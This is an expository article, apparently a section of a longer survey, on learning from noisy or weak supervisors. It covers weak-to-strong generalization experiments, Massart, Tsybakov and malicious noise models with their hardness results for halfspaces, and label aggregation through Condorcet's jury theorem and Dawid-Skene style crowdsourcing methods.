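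Corrections for known noise can still help despite this result. The lower bound covers every pattern of noise with the given ε and κ, and learning is easier when more is known about the pattern, such as the values of ρ₊ and ρ₋.

In many tasks, the signal fades gradually and has no fixed minimum. Zhu and colleagues model this by assuming that the share of inputs with signal strength at or below κ is at most Cκ^α plus a fixed share ε. The excess error then approaches ε at a rate of n^(−α/(2+2α)). If α is 1, halving the error that more labels can remove takes 16 times as many labels, compared with four times when the signal has a fixed minimum. The error that more labels can't remove is the share of inputs where the best guess from the labels differs from the best guess from the truth.

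That share can be far smaller than the noise rate. CIFAR-10N contains photographs in ten categories, labeled by ordinary people, and about 40% of the labels in its worst set are wrong. Zhu and colleagues compared a classifier trained on those labels with one trained on clean labels, and estimated that the signal is zero on at most about 4% of the photographs. They offer this as a conjecture because the two classifiers only approximate the real probabilities.

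### A supervisor that never changes its answer

The supervisors in weak-to-strong experiments are usually models with fixed weights. If such a model always gives its most likely answer, it labels a given input the same way every time, so its noise rate η(x) is 0 where it is right and 1 where it is wrong. A supervisor that is 51% accurate has η(x) = 1 on 49% of inputs and never gives the correct label for them. A deterministic supervisor therefore satisfies η(x) < 1/2 on every input only if it makes no errors.

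A learner can't find the model's errors from its labels alone, just as it couldn't with the consistent labeler that judged statements by their length. Knowing the model's accuracy helps little. If a learner has labels for 100 statements and knows that exactly 51 are right, about 10^29 different sets of correct answers are still possible. Sampling the model's answers at random, instead of always taking the most likely one, doesn't help either. The labels will vary, but the most common label for each input will still be the model's most likely answer.

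Zhu and colleagues use such a supervisor to prove the fixed part of their lower bound. On a share ε of the inputs, it always gives the same label, while the true answer could be any of the K classes. The labels give no information about which class is correct, so any method can only guess on these inputs, and each guess is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K.

Recovery must therefore come from limits on the student, its features or its prior. Suppose a supervisor computes a scrambled numerical code from the text of each statement and gives the wrong answer whenever the code falls in the lowest 49% of its range. The input determines the supervisor's errors, but a student that can't compute the code sees them spread evenly across every kind of statement it can distinguish. For that student the errors are effectively random, and the truth fits the labels best. The "random" flips in computer experiments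 are also of this kind, since a program generates them from a starting number. A student able to compute the code could fit every label and would end at 51% accuracy, unless its prior made such a rule unlikely.

Li and Cai make this dependence on the student precise for linear models. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The student does better in the first world because the largest part of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that it can't represent, so it filters that part out. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a similar explanation for students in general, that they correct their supervisor when they can't fit its mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere.

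### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested this directly in an appendix. They trained linear classifiers, as supervisors and student, on the internal features that a mid-sized language model computed for a set of science questions. The supervisors used only the first k features, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. After training on 10,000 questions, each supervisor labeled another 13,000 for the student.

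The students barely improved on these supervisors, and they agreed with the supervisors' labels far more often than those labels were correct. The team then replaced each supervisor's labels with ground-truth labels, flipping some at random until the accuracy matched the supervisor's. Students trained on the noisy labels became much more accurate than the labels were.

In a third version, the team combined the two kinds of error by adding random flips to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student's accuracy ended up close to that of the supervisor's labels before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the majority-label argument predicts.

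The appendix also compares six sets of labels for each of several language tasks, all with the same error rate. One came from a real weak model. The team made the other five by flipping correct labels:

- on random examples;
- on the longest examples;
- on the shortest examples;
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident;
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was most confidently correct.

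The performance gap recovered and the course of training both varied greatly across the six kinds of error. Students trained on random flips often kept improving throughout. Those trained on a real weak model's errors often improved at first, then began to copy the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest examples, which is a very easy pattern to learn, students learned to copy them much faster. Burns and colleagues caution that random flips are an unrealistic stand-in for human errors, and that it is trivial to pick an error pattern that generalizes well.

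Xu, James and Ryu (2026) ran a larger comparison on medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical figures and their captions, to label 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not. It was 72.8% accurate, well above chance. They trained some students on these labels and others on correct labels flipped at random to give the same error rate. Every student also received between 10 and 1,000 correct labels. They measured the students by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, for which chance is 0.5. Students trained on BiomedCLIP's labels scored 0.84 to 0.85, and those trained on randomly flipped labels scored 0.94 to 0.96.

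BiomedCLIP's own AUC was 0.84, so the students had essentially copied it. The student's architecture hardly mattered, since six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all ended between 0.841 and 0.865. Students trained on 5,000 correct labels alone reached 0.970, and adding BiomedCLIP's 50,000 labels lowered their AUC to 0.874.

On chest X-rays the order reversed, and BiomedCLIP's labels beat random flips by 0.03 to 0.04. The students had to detect 15 categories, most of them rare. If a condition appears in 20 of 1,000 X-rays, flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 14 correct positives among 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP only judged whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that is a useful clue to almost every disease. Because 28.3% is still below one half, random flips would lose their disadvantage with enough labels, but these students had only 5,000 noisy ones.

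The same X-ray labels contain errors that more data would only reinforce. Xu and colleagues used the abnormality score as the label for all 15 categories, including "No Finding", which means a normal X-ray. Students trained mostly on these labels had an AUC of 0.284 for that category, well below chance. Reversing their ranking would have given 0.716. The labels contained plenty of information about which X-rays were normal, but a learner would need outside information to know that the ranking was reversed.

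Burns and colleagues also made imitation as easy as possible by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak supervisor's label, so the student could copy it. The average performance gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With a training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels, it fell from around 80% to 4.6%.

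In the ordinary experiments, where the student had to infer the weak model's errors on its own, larger students copied fewer of them than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to fit those errors. Capacity alone therefore doesn't determine what a student learns from a limited number of labels.

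## Learning when the error rate varies or an adversary chooses the errors

If a supervisor is right more often than not on every question, unlimited labels are enough to determine the truth. Finding the truth in a reasonable time can still be much harder when the error rate varies between questions than when it is uniform. If an adversary can choose the questions as well as the labels, there is a level of error that the student can't get below, even with more labels or computing time.

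### How much freedom the source of errors has

Theorists describe noise by imagining an adversary who wants the student to fail, and then limiting what that adversary may do.

| Noise model | What the adversary may do |
|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Nothing: every label flips with the same probability η |
| Massart | Set a noise rate η(x) for each input, up to a bound η below one half |
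| Tsybakov | Set rates up to one half, but rates close to one half only on a small share of inputs |
| Agnostic | Flip a fixed share of the labels, on any inputs |
| Malicious | Replace a randomly chosen share η of the examples with any inputs and labels |
| Nasty | Look at the whole dataset, choose which examples to corrupt, and replace them with anything |

Under Massart noise, the learner may know the upper bound η on the error rate but not the error rate η(x) at each input x. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an equivalent description, which goes back to Robert Sloan in 1988. The label is correct with probability 1 − η, and an adversary picks it with probability η. The adversary can pick the correct label, so the supervisor's error rate may be far below η on some inputs.

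Nasser and Tiegel (2022), in *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, define Tsybakov noise with two constants, A > 0 and α between 0 and 1. For every t between 0 and 1/2, the share of inputs with η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t must be at most

A × t^(α/(1−α))

Under the Tsybakov condition with A = 1 and α = 1/2, the supervisor can be 60% accurate or worse on at most 10% of inputs, and 51% accurate or worse on at most 1%. A supervisor that is 51% accurate on every input satisfies the Massart condition with η = 0.49, but with the same α it satisfies the Tsybakov condition only if A is at least 100.

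Agnostic noise can depend on the inputs in any way. A model with fixed weights that always gives the same wrong answers on 49% of inputs produces this kind of noise.

Each of the first four models in the table includes the one before it, given suitable constants. Malicious noise doesn't fit neatly into that order, because an agnostic adversary chooses which examples to corrupt but can change only their labels, while a malicious adversary gets a random selection of examples but can change both their inputs and labels. A nasty adversary can choose the examples and change both their inputs and labels.

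### Halfspaces under uniform noise

Most of the theory concerns halfspaces, which are rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. A spam filter that adds up points for suspicious words is a halfspace. So are linear classifiers trained on a language model's internal features, like the ones in Burns and colleagues' appendix.

A rule's noisy error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the supervisor's label, and its clean error is the share on which it disagrees with the correct label. The true rule has a clean error of zero, and its noisy error, usually written OPT, is the average of η(x) over the inputs.

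Without noise, linear programming finds, in polynomial time, a halfspace that fits all the labels. Polynomial time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Avrim Blum and colleagues showed in the 1990s that halfspaces can also be learned in polynomial time under random classification noise. Their algorithm can bring the noisy error arbitrarily close to η, and therefore the clean error arbitrarily close to zero.

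*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that learning with Massart noise takes essentially the same number of labels as learning with clean labels, as long as η stays a fixed distance below one half. But finding an efficient algorithm was an open problem for three decades. Before 2019, nobody had one that could guarantee even 49% noisy error when the supervisor was at least 99% accurate on every input. This was true even for disjunctions, which are simple halfspaces that output "yes" if any of certain features is present.

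Varying noise is harder to correct for because it distorts averages unevenly. Statistical query algorithms use only averages over the data, and uniform noise shrinks all the relevant averages by the same factor, so Kearns's conversion lets these algorithms correct for it. Under Massart noise, each input's contribution shrinks by its own unknown factor.

Suppose a feature is unrelated to the truth, so half of the inputs that have it are really "yes". If the supervisor labels these inputs with 99% accuracy when the truth is "yes" and 51% accuracy when it is "no", it will label 74% of them "yes", and the feature will look like strong evidence for "yes". More labels won't correct this bias, because they only make the estimate of 74% more precise.

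### An algorithm that reaches η + ε

The same distortion defeats the usual way of training a linear classifier, minimizing a convex loss such as the logistic loss over all the data. (A convex loss has no suboptimal local minima for training to get stuck in.) Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos proved that under Massart noise, the minimizer of any convex loss of this kind may be no better than guessing, even if no input lies close to the true boundary. Their algorithm also minimizes a convex loss, but it uses the resulting classifier only on inputs where it can check the classifier's accuracy.

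1. Pick a number λ slightly above η. For a candidate halfspace, charge each example (1 − λ) times its distance from the boundary if the label disagrees with the candidate, and credit it λ times that distance if the label agrees.
2. Use gradient descent to find a halfspace whose total charge is negative.
3. Find a cutoff distance beyond which that halfspace disagrees with at most a share λ of the labels. Accept its answers there.
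4. Set those inputs aside and repeat on the rest, until less than a share ε remains.

An input's average charge is the candidate's error rate on that input minus λ, all multiplied by the input's distance from the boundary. The true halfspace's error rate, η(x), is always below λ, so its total charge is negative, and there is a negative total for gradient descent to find. Step 3 uses a cutoff because weighting an input by its distance is equivalent to counting it once for every cutoff below that distance. The total charge is therefore a sum over cutoffs, and if it is negative, the error rate on inputs beyond at least one cutoff must be below λ.

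The final classifier is a list of halfspaces with cutoffs, and each input gets its answer from the first halfspace whose cutoff it clears. If some inputs lie very close to the true boundary, the algorithm first removes outliers and rescales the data. According to *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025), when there is a gap around the boundary, learning to this level of error is no harder with Massart noise than with random noise.

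The algorithm guarantees a noisy error of at most η + ε, where η is the upper bound on the supervisor's error rate on any input, not its average error rate. This guarantee is strong if the supervisor is at least 99% accurate on every input. But if the supervisor is perfect on 99% of inputs and 51% accurate on the rest, the guarantee is only 49% + ε, even though the true rule disagrees with just 0.49% of the labels.

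When η is near one half, the guarantee puts almost no limit on clean error. Suppose the supervisor is perfect on 4% of inputs and 51% accurate on the other 96%. A student that is right on the 4% and wrong on the rest disagrees with 0.96 × 51%, or just under 49%, of the labels. It meets the guarantee despite a clean error of 96%. Under uniform noise at the same η, a noisy error of 49.1% would mean a clean error of only 5%.

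### Evidence that fast algorithms can't do much better

*Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) proves that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee a noisy error below some constant fraction of η. An algorithm is efficient here if the number of queries and the precision they require grow only polynomially with the number of features. As η approaches one half, the lower limit on the error approaches η.

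Nasser and Tiegel closed the remaining gap, showing that the limit is η for every η up to and including one half. This holds even if every noise rate is either 0 or η and the noisy share of inputs shrinks toward zero as the number of features grows. With η = 1/2, nearly every label is then correct and a tiny share are coin tosses, yet no efficient statistical query algorithm is guaranteed to do noticeably better than guessing. Because so few labels are wrong, this is true whether error is measured against the noisy labels or the clean ones. In the worst case, then, a halfspace can be harder to learn from a supervisor that is almost always right than from one that is 51% accurate with uniform random errors.

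The problem becomes easy again when errors are rare enough. If the fraction of wrong labels is much less than ε/N, where N is the number of features, a learner can draw the roughly N/ε examples it needs and expect all their labels to be correct.

The result for Tsybakov noise follows from the result for Massart noise. Nasser and Tiegel take a problem in which a vanishing share of inputs has a noise rate extremely close to one half and all other labels are correct. This share is small enough to satisfy the Tsybakov condition. Efficient statistical query algorithms therefore can't get noticeably below 50% noisy error under Tsybakov noise either, although a learner with unlimited time would need only a polynomial number of labels.

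Neither proof covers algorithms that work on individual examples, such as the algebra that solves noiseless parities. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) covers every polynomial-time algorithm by assuming that the Learning with Errors problem is hard. In that problem, a solver sees many linear equations in n secret numbers and must tell whether their answers are correct up to small random errors or completely random. If no algorithm can do this in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a noisy error below a constant fraction of η. The theorem covers small constant values of η, not values near one half.

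That assumption came under scrutiny in November 2026, when Anthropic reported a new attack on a related family of problems. According to a statement by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), the attack requires a quantum computer and exploits extra algebraic structure that some cryptosystems add for efficiency. Anthropic found no improvement against the unstructured version, which the hardness proof uses. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation ChatGPT wrote at Nigel Smart's prompting, describes an attack for ordinary computers that builds on the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Its exponent is smaller than n only by a factor of about √(log n), so the attack would be too slow to contradict the assumption even if it worked on the unstructured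 version.

### Why the hard problems look like noise

In the hard cases used in these proofs, the information needed to classify a point lies along a single hidden direction. The points follow a bell curve in every other direction. Along the hidden one, the points labeled "yes" lie in thin, evenly spaced slices, and the points labeled "no" lie in similar slices shifted slightly to the side. Anyone who knew the direction could classify almost every point by checking which slice it falls in.

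Nasser and Tiegel choose the slices so that each set has nearly the same mean, variance and higher moments as a bell curve. A statistical query therefore returns almost the same answer as it would if the labels were unrelated to the inputs, unless the query lines up with the hidden direction. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, so an algorithm can't try them all.

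Far from the center, the "yes" and "no" slices coincide. The true rule gives "yes" there, but the supervisor labels points "no" with probability η. Labels are wrong only in this region, which contains very few points. The construction needs the region because a rule described by a finite formula can't alternate between slices forever. Overall, a share η of the labels are "no", so a student that always answers "yes" has a noisy error of η. By the theorem, no efficient statistical query algorithm can do noticeably better than this student.

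Alternating slices don't form a halfspace in the original coordinates, but they do if the features include enough products of coordinates. With 100 coordinates, for example, any polynomial rule of degree 3 is a halfspace over 176,851 features. The inputs to that halfspace are very unusual, because 100 numbers determine all 176,851 features.

### Better results when the inputs follow a bell curve

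The slices can't mislead a learner if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, which is a bell curve in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that a halfspace is then close enough to a low-degree polynomial that its labels must detectably change some simple average.

*Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) reviews and extends the resulting algorithms. If the boundary passes through the center of the cloud, so that the classes are equal in size, earlier algorithms reach a noisy error of OPT + ε. The number of labels and the running time they need are polynomial in d (the number of features), 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η). For a supervisor that is at least 51% accurate on every input, 1/(1 − 2η) is 50 and the clean error is at most 50ε.

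When the classes are unequal and η is a fixed distance below one half, their algorithm uses about d^(log(1/r)) labels, where r is the share of inputs in the rarer class. They also prove that statistical query algorithms can't avoid this kind of growth. They leave open how many labels are needed when the classes are unequal and η is very close to one half.

The bound on η(x) can even equal one half. Human annotators often guess at random on hard cases, which gives η(x) = 1/2 on those inputs and a much lower rate elsewhere. With Gaussian inputs, the team's algorithm still reaches a noisy error of OPT + ε using about d^(log(1/ε)) labels. The team again proves a nearly matching lower bound. For a fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in d.

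The guarantee does not bound clean error on inputs that the annotators labelled by coin toss, because every answer there agrees with half the labels. If they labelled every input this way, any rule would satisfy the guarantee.

These results apply only if the inputs are close enough to Gaussian, which may be unknown. Testable learning pairs the learning algorithm with a check on the data. If the check passes, the guarantee holds, and truly Gaussian data should pass with high probability. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies such checks for halfspaces with any threshold.

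### When the adversary also chooses the inputs

Under both Massart and malicious noise, the adversary gets control of a random share η of the examples. The difference is that a malicious adversary can change the inputs, which allows it to concentrate its errors where they do the most damage. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that a learner can guarantee a clean error below ε on each class only if

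η < ε/(1 + ε)

To guarantee 90% accuracy, the share of malicious examples must be below about 9.1%. Giving the learner more examples or time doesn't raise this limit. It applies to any collection of rules containing two that each label positive some input the other labels negative, and that agree on at least one positive input and one negative input.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose there are four kinds of email: prize offers, which are always spam; personal letters, which never are; newsletters; and receipts. In world A newsletters are spam and receipts are not. In world B it is the other way round.

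| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest spam examples | 900 prize offers, 100 newsletters | 900 prize offers, 100 receipts |
| Honest non-spam examples | 900 letters, 100 receipts | 900 letters, 100 newsletters |
| Adversary's "spam" | 100 receipts | 100 newsletters |
| Adversary's "non-spam" | 100 newsletters | 100 receipts |

In both worlds, the student sees 900 prize offers, 100 newsletters and 100 receipts labeled as spam, and 900 letters, 100 newsletters and 100 receipts labeled as non-spam. The adversary supplies 200 of the 2,200 examples, which is one in eleven, or ε/(1 + ε) for ε = 0.1. If the student classifies newsletters as spam, it misclassifies 10% of the honest non-spam in world B, and if it classifies them as non-spam, it misclassifies 10% of the honest spam in world A.

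The formula implies that a student with fixed answers can't guarantee a clean error below η/(1 − η). Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, note that randomized answers can improve on this. In the email example, tossing a coin for every newsletter and receipt gives an expected error of 5%. But if the adversary controls 49% of the examples, the disputed kinds of email can make up 96% of each class, and a student that tosses coins for them is right only 52% of the time. If each label were instead flipped at random with probability 49%, a student with enough labels could bring its error as close to zero as desired.

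Malicious noise is much less destructive at low rates. Kearns and Li show that, for a finite collection of rules, a rule that fits nearly as many examples as the best one will have a clean error below ε if η is less than ε/4, though finding such a rule may take a very long time. They also show that a student needs to see both classes, because if it receives only examples labeled "yes", even random classification noise must stay below ε/(1 + ε).

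The error floor for fixed answers is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise. Blanc and colleagues found that the two kinds of noise are otherwise about equally hard to handle for algorithms that must work on every distribution of inputs, but can differ greatly when the distribution is fixed. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can learn some rules to high accuracy despite malicious noise, while a nasty adversary with a thousandth of the noise rate can keep every efficient algorithm below 51% accuracy on the same rules.

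In most weak-to-strong experiments, the researchers choose the inputs and the supervisor only labels them, so these limits don't apply directly. They are more relevant to poisoned datasets and to supervisors that write their own training examples.

### What worst-case hardness means for a pretrained student

The lower bounds for Massart noise rule out an efficient algorithm that works for every halfspace and every distribution of inputs, but any particular supervisor may still be easy to learn from. In the hard cases, which resemble cryptography more than ordinary mistakes, the errors lie on interleaved slices along one hidden direction. It would be surprising if a small language model's errors followed that pattern.

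A student with a strong prior may also avoid the long search that makes these problems hard. The Hoeffding argument for uniform noise also applies to Massart noise, because a wrong rule is at least as easy to detect as it would be if every input had the highest allowed noise rate. So if pretraining has narrowed the candidates to a million rules, the same 9.6 million labels are enough, provided their errors are independent and the supervisor is at least 51% accurate on every input. A computer can easily check a million rules one by one.

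In the hard cases, unlabeled inputs wouldn't provide such a short list, because the statistical query bounds also cover averages of the inputs alone. Pretraining would need to supply outside information, such as text in which people already use the concept the labels are meant to teach.

The negative result about convex losses is closer to everyday practice, because researchers often train a linear classifier on a pretrained model's features with the logistic loss. If the supervisor's reliability varies with those features, the classifier can learn where the supervisor is reliable instead of which label is correct, as with the irrelevant feature that received 74% "yes" labels. This can happen even when the majority label is right on every input. Whether it does depends on how the features are distributed, so worst-case theorems can't determine it.

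More computing power can't overcome Kearns and Li's limit, but prior knowledge sometimes can. Their argument assumes that the student treats both spam rules as possible. A student that already treats newsletters as spam because of its pretraining will classify them correctly in world A despite the adversary. In world B the same student will misclassify every newsletter, and the labels will provide no evidence that it is wrong.

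## Combining many near-chance labelers

Combining answers from thousands of different labelers can produce a nearly certain answer, even if each barely beats a coin flip. How much the extra labelers help depends mostly on whether they make the same mistakes. Asking one deterministic model the same question again adds no information, because it gives the same answer every time.

### The jury theorem

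Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns jurors who vote independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. As the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right rises toward 1.

Suppose each of n voters is right with probability 1/2 + γ. The number of correct votes averages n/2 + nγ, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. The majority is wrong only if the count falls at least nγ below its average, which is 2γ√n standard deviations. By the normal approximation, the jury is therefore right with probability of about

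Φ(2γ√n)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Φ reaches 95% at z = 1.645, so 95% accuracy takes about 270 voters who are right 55% of the time, or 6,800 who are right 51% of the time. The number grows as 1/γ², like the number of labels a student needs under random noise.

### When voters share mistakes

Real voters tend to stumble on the same questions. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if one voter's mistake gives no clue about the other's, and 1 if they always err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics to convert n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

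n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, even a million voters are equivalent to about 20 independent ones. Substituting 1/ρ for n in the jury formula gives a limiting accuracy of Φ(2γ/√ρ), which at this ρ is about 54% for voters who are right 51% of the time.

| Voters | 51% accurate, independent | 51% accurate, ρ = 0.05 | 55% accurate, independent | 55% accurate, ρ = 0.05 |
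|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 53% | 84% | 66% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 54% | 99.9% | 67% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 54% | 100% | 67% |

For 51% voters to reach 95% under this formula, ρ would have to be below about 0.00015.

The limit assumes that voters share errors because questions differ in difficulty. Each question has its own probability P that a randomly chosen voter gets it right, and voters answer independently once the question is fixed. P averages 1/2 + γ over all questions, and a variance of about ρ/4 in P produces a correlation of ρ between voters. An unlimited jury is right on every question where P is above 1/2. If P follows a bell curve, the share of such questions is Φ(2γ/√ρ). Since P equals 1 − η(x), correlation between voters is the same thing as instance-dependent noise.

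If P doesn't follow a bell curve, the formula can be badly wrong. In the earlier 52.1% example, where the majority label is right on only 10% of statements, the correlation is about 0.035 and the formula predicts 59%. Now suppose voters are right 50.1% of the time on 98% of statements and 95% of the time on the other 2%. Their average accuracy is 51% and the formula predicts 56%, but an unlimited jury would be right on every statement.

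### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Majority voting gives every labeler the same weight. If the labelers' errors are independent and each labeler's accuracy p is known, the best weight for a vote is log(p/(1 − p)). One labeler who is right 80% of the time then outweighs 34 labelers who are each right 51% of the time.

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each labeler's accuracy when nobody has the correct answers. They applied the method to patient records, where several clinicians may classify the same patient differently.

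The method estimates labelers' accuracy from how often they agree. Two labelers with edges γ₁ and γ₂ and independent errors agree with probability 1/2 + 2γ₁γ₂. With three labelers, there are three agreement rates and three unknown edges. For example, if A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%, these rates are consistent with A being right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%.

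For two classes, Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, write out a simplified version of the algorithm:

1. Start with a rough probability of "yes" for each question, such as the share of labelers who answered "yes".
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy as their average agreement with these probabilities.
3. Update the probability of "yes" for each question. Multiply the accuracies of the labelers who said "yes" by one minus the accuracies of those who said "no". Do the reverse for "no", then scale the two products so they add up to 1.
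4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose a labeler with an estimated accuracy of 90% says "yes" and two with 60% say "no". The products are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 for "no". The probability of "yes" is therefore 80%, although the majority said "no".

With more classes, each labeler gets a table showing how often they label one class as another. No round worsens the fit to the labels, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that is not the best one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) avoid this in *Spectral Methods meet EM* by dividing the labelers into three groups and using the relationships between the groups' labels to choose a starting point. They prove that a single round from there gives a nearly optimal result. Individual labelers may be poor, but within each group the correct label must on average be more common than any particular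 wrong one.

Near chance, agreement between labelers gives very little information. Two labelers who are each 51% accurate agree on 50.02% of questions, and they would need to share about 25 million questions before that 0.02-point difference from chance equaled two standard deviations.

### How large a crowd must be before weighting helps

Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, found how much work a crowd must do before its labelers' reliability can be inferred. Their model assigns questions to labelers at random, with ℓ labelers per question and r questions per labeler. They measure the crowd's quality by q, the average of (2p − 1)² across all labelers, where p is each labeler's accuracy.

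Like Dawid and Skene's, their algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each labeler's reliability, giving more weight to labelers whose other answers agree with the current estimates. It needs on the order of (1/q) log(1/ε) labels per question to reach an error rate of ε. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, while majority voting can need a number of labels that grows like 1/q².

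Two crowds can have the same average accuracy of 51% and very different values of q. In a uniform crowd, everyone is right 51% of the time and q is 0.0004. In a mixed crowd, 2% of labelers are experts who are always right, the other 98% guess at random, and q is 0.02. Majority voting needs about 6,800 votes per question to reach 95% accuracy in either crowd. But someone who knew which labelers in the mixed crowd were the experts would need only 114 labels per question, because they would guess only when no expert had answered.

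The mixed crowd resembles the earlier labeler who knew 2% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest, except that each label now comes with a name that can reveal which labels to trust. In theory, finding the experts from the labels takes only a constant factor more labels. But the constant in the proof is large, so the proof guarantees 95% accuracy in the mixed crowd only with about 5,900 labels per question.

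The algorithm improves on majority voting only if

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

In simulations below this threshold, each extra round of the algorithm made the answers worse, and Karger and colleagues saw similar behavior in other methods, including Dawid and Skene's. For the mixed crowd, the product (ℓ − 1)(r − 1) must exceed 2,500, so 60 labels per question and 60 questions per labeler are enough. For the uniform crowd, the product must exceed 6.25 million, which takes more than 2,500 of each. However, equal weights are ideal for that crowd.

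The team also tried the method on 28 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each judged 50 color comparisons. They estimated q at 0.175, which put the threshold at about five labels per question. The algorithm began to beat majority voting at eight labels per question.

### A good crowd and its mirror image

The agreement rates of 74%, 58% and 56% also fit labelers who are right 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Reversing every true answer and replacing each accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the probability of every possible set of labels unchanged. Collecting more labels therefore can't show which of the two sets of accuracies is correct.

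Karger and colleagues break the tie by assuming that labelers are right more than half the time on average. They suggest that one could instead define the truth as whatever most of the crowd believes, but then the majority could never be wrong. Gao and Zhou require the average accuracy to exceed one half by a small margin. For 100 labelers and a million questions, an average of about 50.07% is enough, provided that enough individual labelers are far from chance in either direction. A labeler who is right 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, once the algorithm reverses the first labeler's answers.

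This assumption could easily be false for a crowd that averages 51% accuracy, but checking it may take little work. If the algorithm has recovered either nearly all the true answers or nearly all their opposites, about ten questions with known answers are enough to tell which.

Such a check can't correct shared errors. Dawid and Skene's model assumes that labelers err independently on items with the same true answer. If a large group marks every statement of more than twelve words as true, its members will agree perfectly on those statements, and the algorithm will rate them as experts.

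### One label each, or many labels on a few examples

Majority voting uses only the labels for a given question to answer it, while a student can also learn from the labels for other questions. Getting 10,000 questions 90% right by majority vote takes about 41 million labels from independent labelers who are each right 51% of the time. A student choosing among a million rules needs at most 9.6 million labels to reach the same accuracy on those questions or any others from the same source.

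Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, asked how to spend a fixed labeling budget when unlabeled examples are free. With one label per example, Dawid and Skene's algorithm fails because its initial guess is simply that label, which makes every labeler look perfect. Khetan and colleagues use the student's predictions in place of other labelers' answers:

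1. Train the student on the raw labels.
2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy from how often they agree with the student.
3. Retrain the student, giving more influence to labels from reliable labelers.

In a two-class task, a label from someone with an estimated accuracy of 90% counts as 0.9 of a vote for that answer and 0.1 for the other. A label from someone guessing at random counts as 0.5 of a vote for each answer, so it has no effect. Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments.

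They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with 100 simulated labelers. Each labeler had a 20% chance of being someone who was always right, and otherwise picked categories at random, so about 28% of labels were correct. For a fixed number of labels, error was lowest when each photograph was labeled only once, which allowed more photographs to be labeled. The same was true on ImageNet with simulated labelers, and on photographs whose objects were labeled by real crowd workers.

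The proof that one label per example is best covers only two-class tasks with labelers who are at least 82.5% accurate. Earlier studies reviewed in the same paper found repeated labels useful when labelers are poor, but those studies didn't use the student's predictions to infer the true labels.

The 1/γ² law gives a rough estimate of how much information majority voting loses when labelers are near chance and their errors are independent and random. A majority of 101 voters who are each 51% accurate is right 58% of the time, and one label that is 58% accurate carries about as much information as 64 labels that are 51% accurate. Training only on the majority's verdict therefore loses over a third of the information in the votes, because it discards the size of the majority. Keeping all 101 votes avoids this loss, and collecting one vote on each of 101 examples also covers more of the task.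 This estimate assumes that the student can find the rule that best fits the noisy labels. A network that memorizes its training labels may do better with fewer, cleaner ones.

### Why boosting is different

Boosting also builds an accurate classifier from rules that barely beat chance, but it trains on correct labels. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that this is possible, and he and Yoav Freund later developed AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm.

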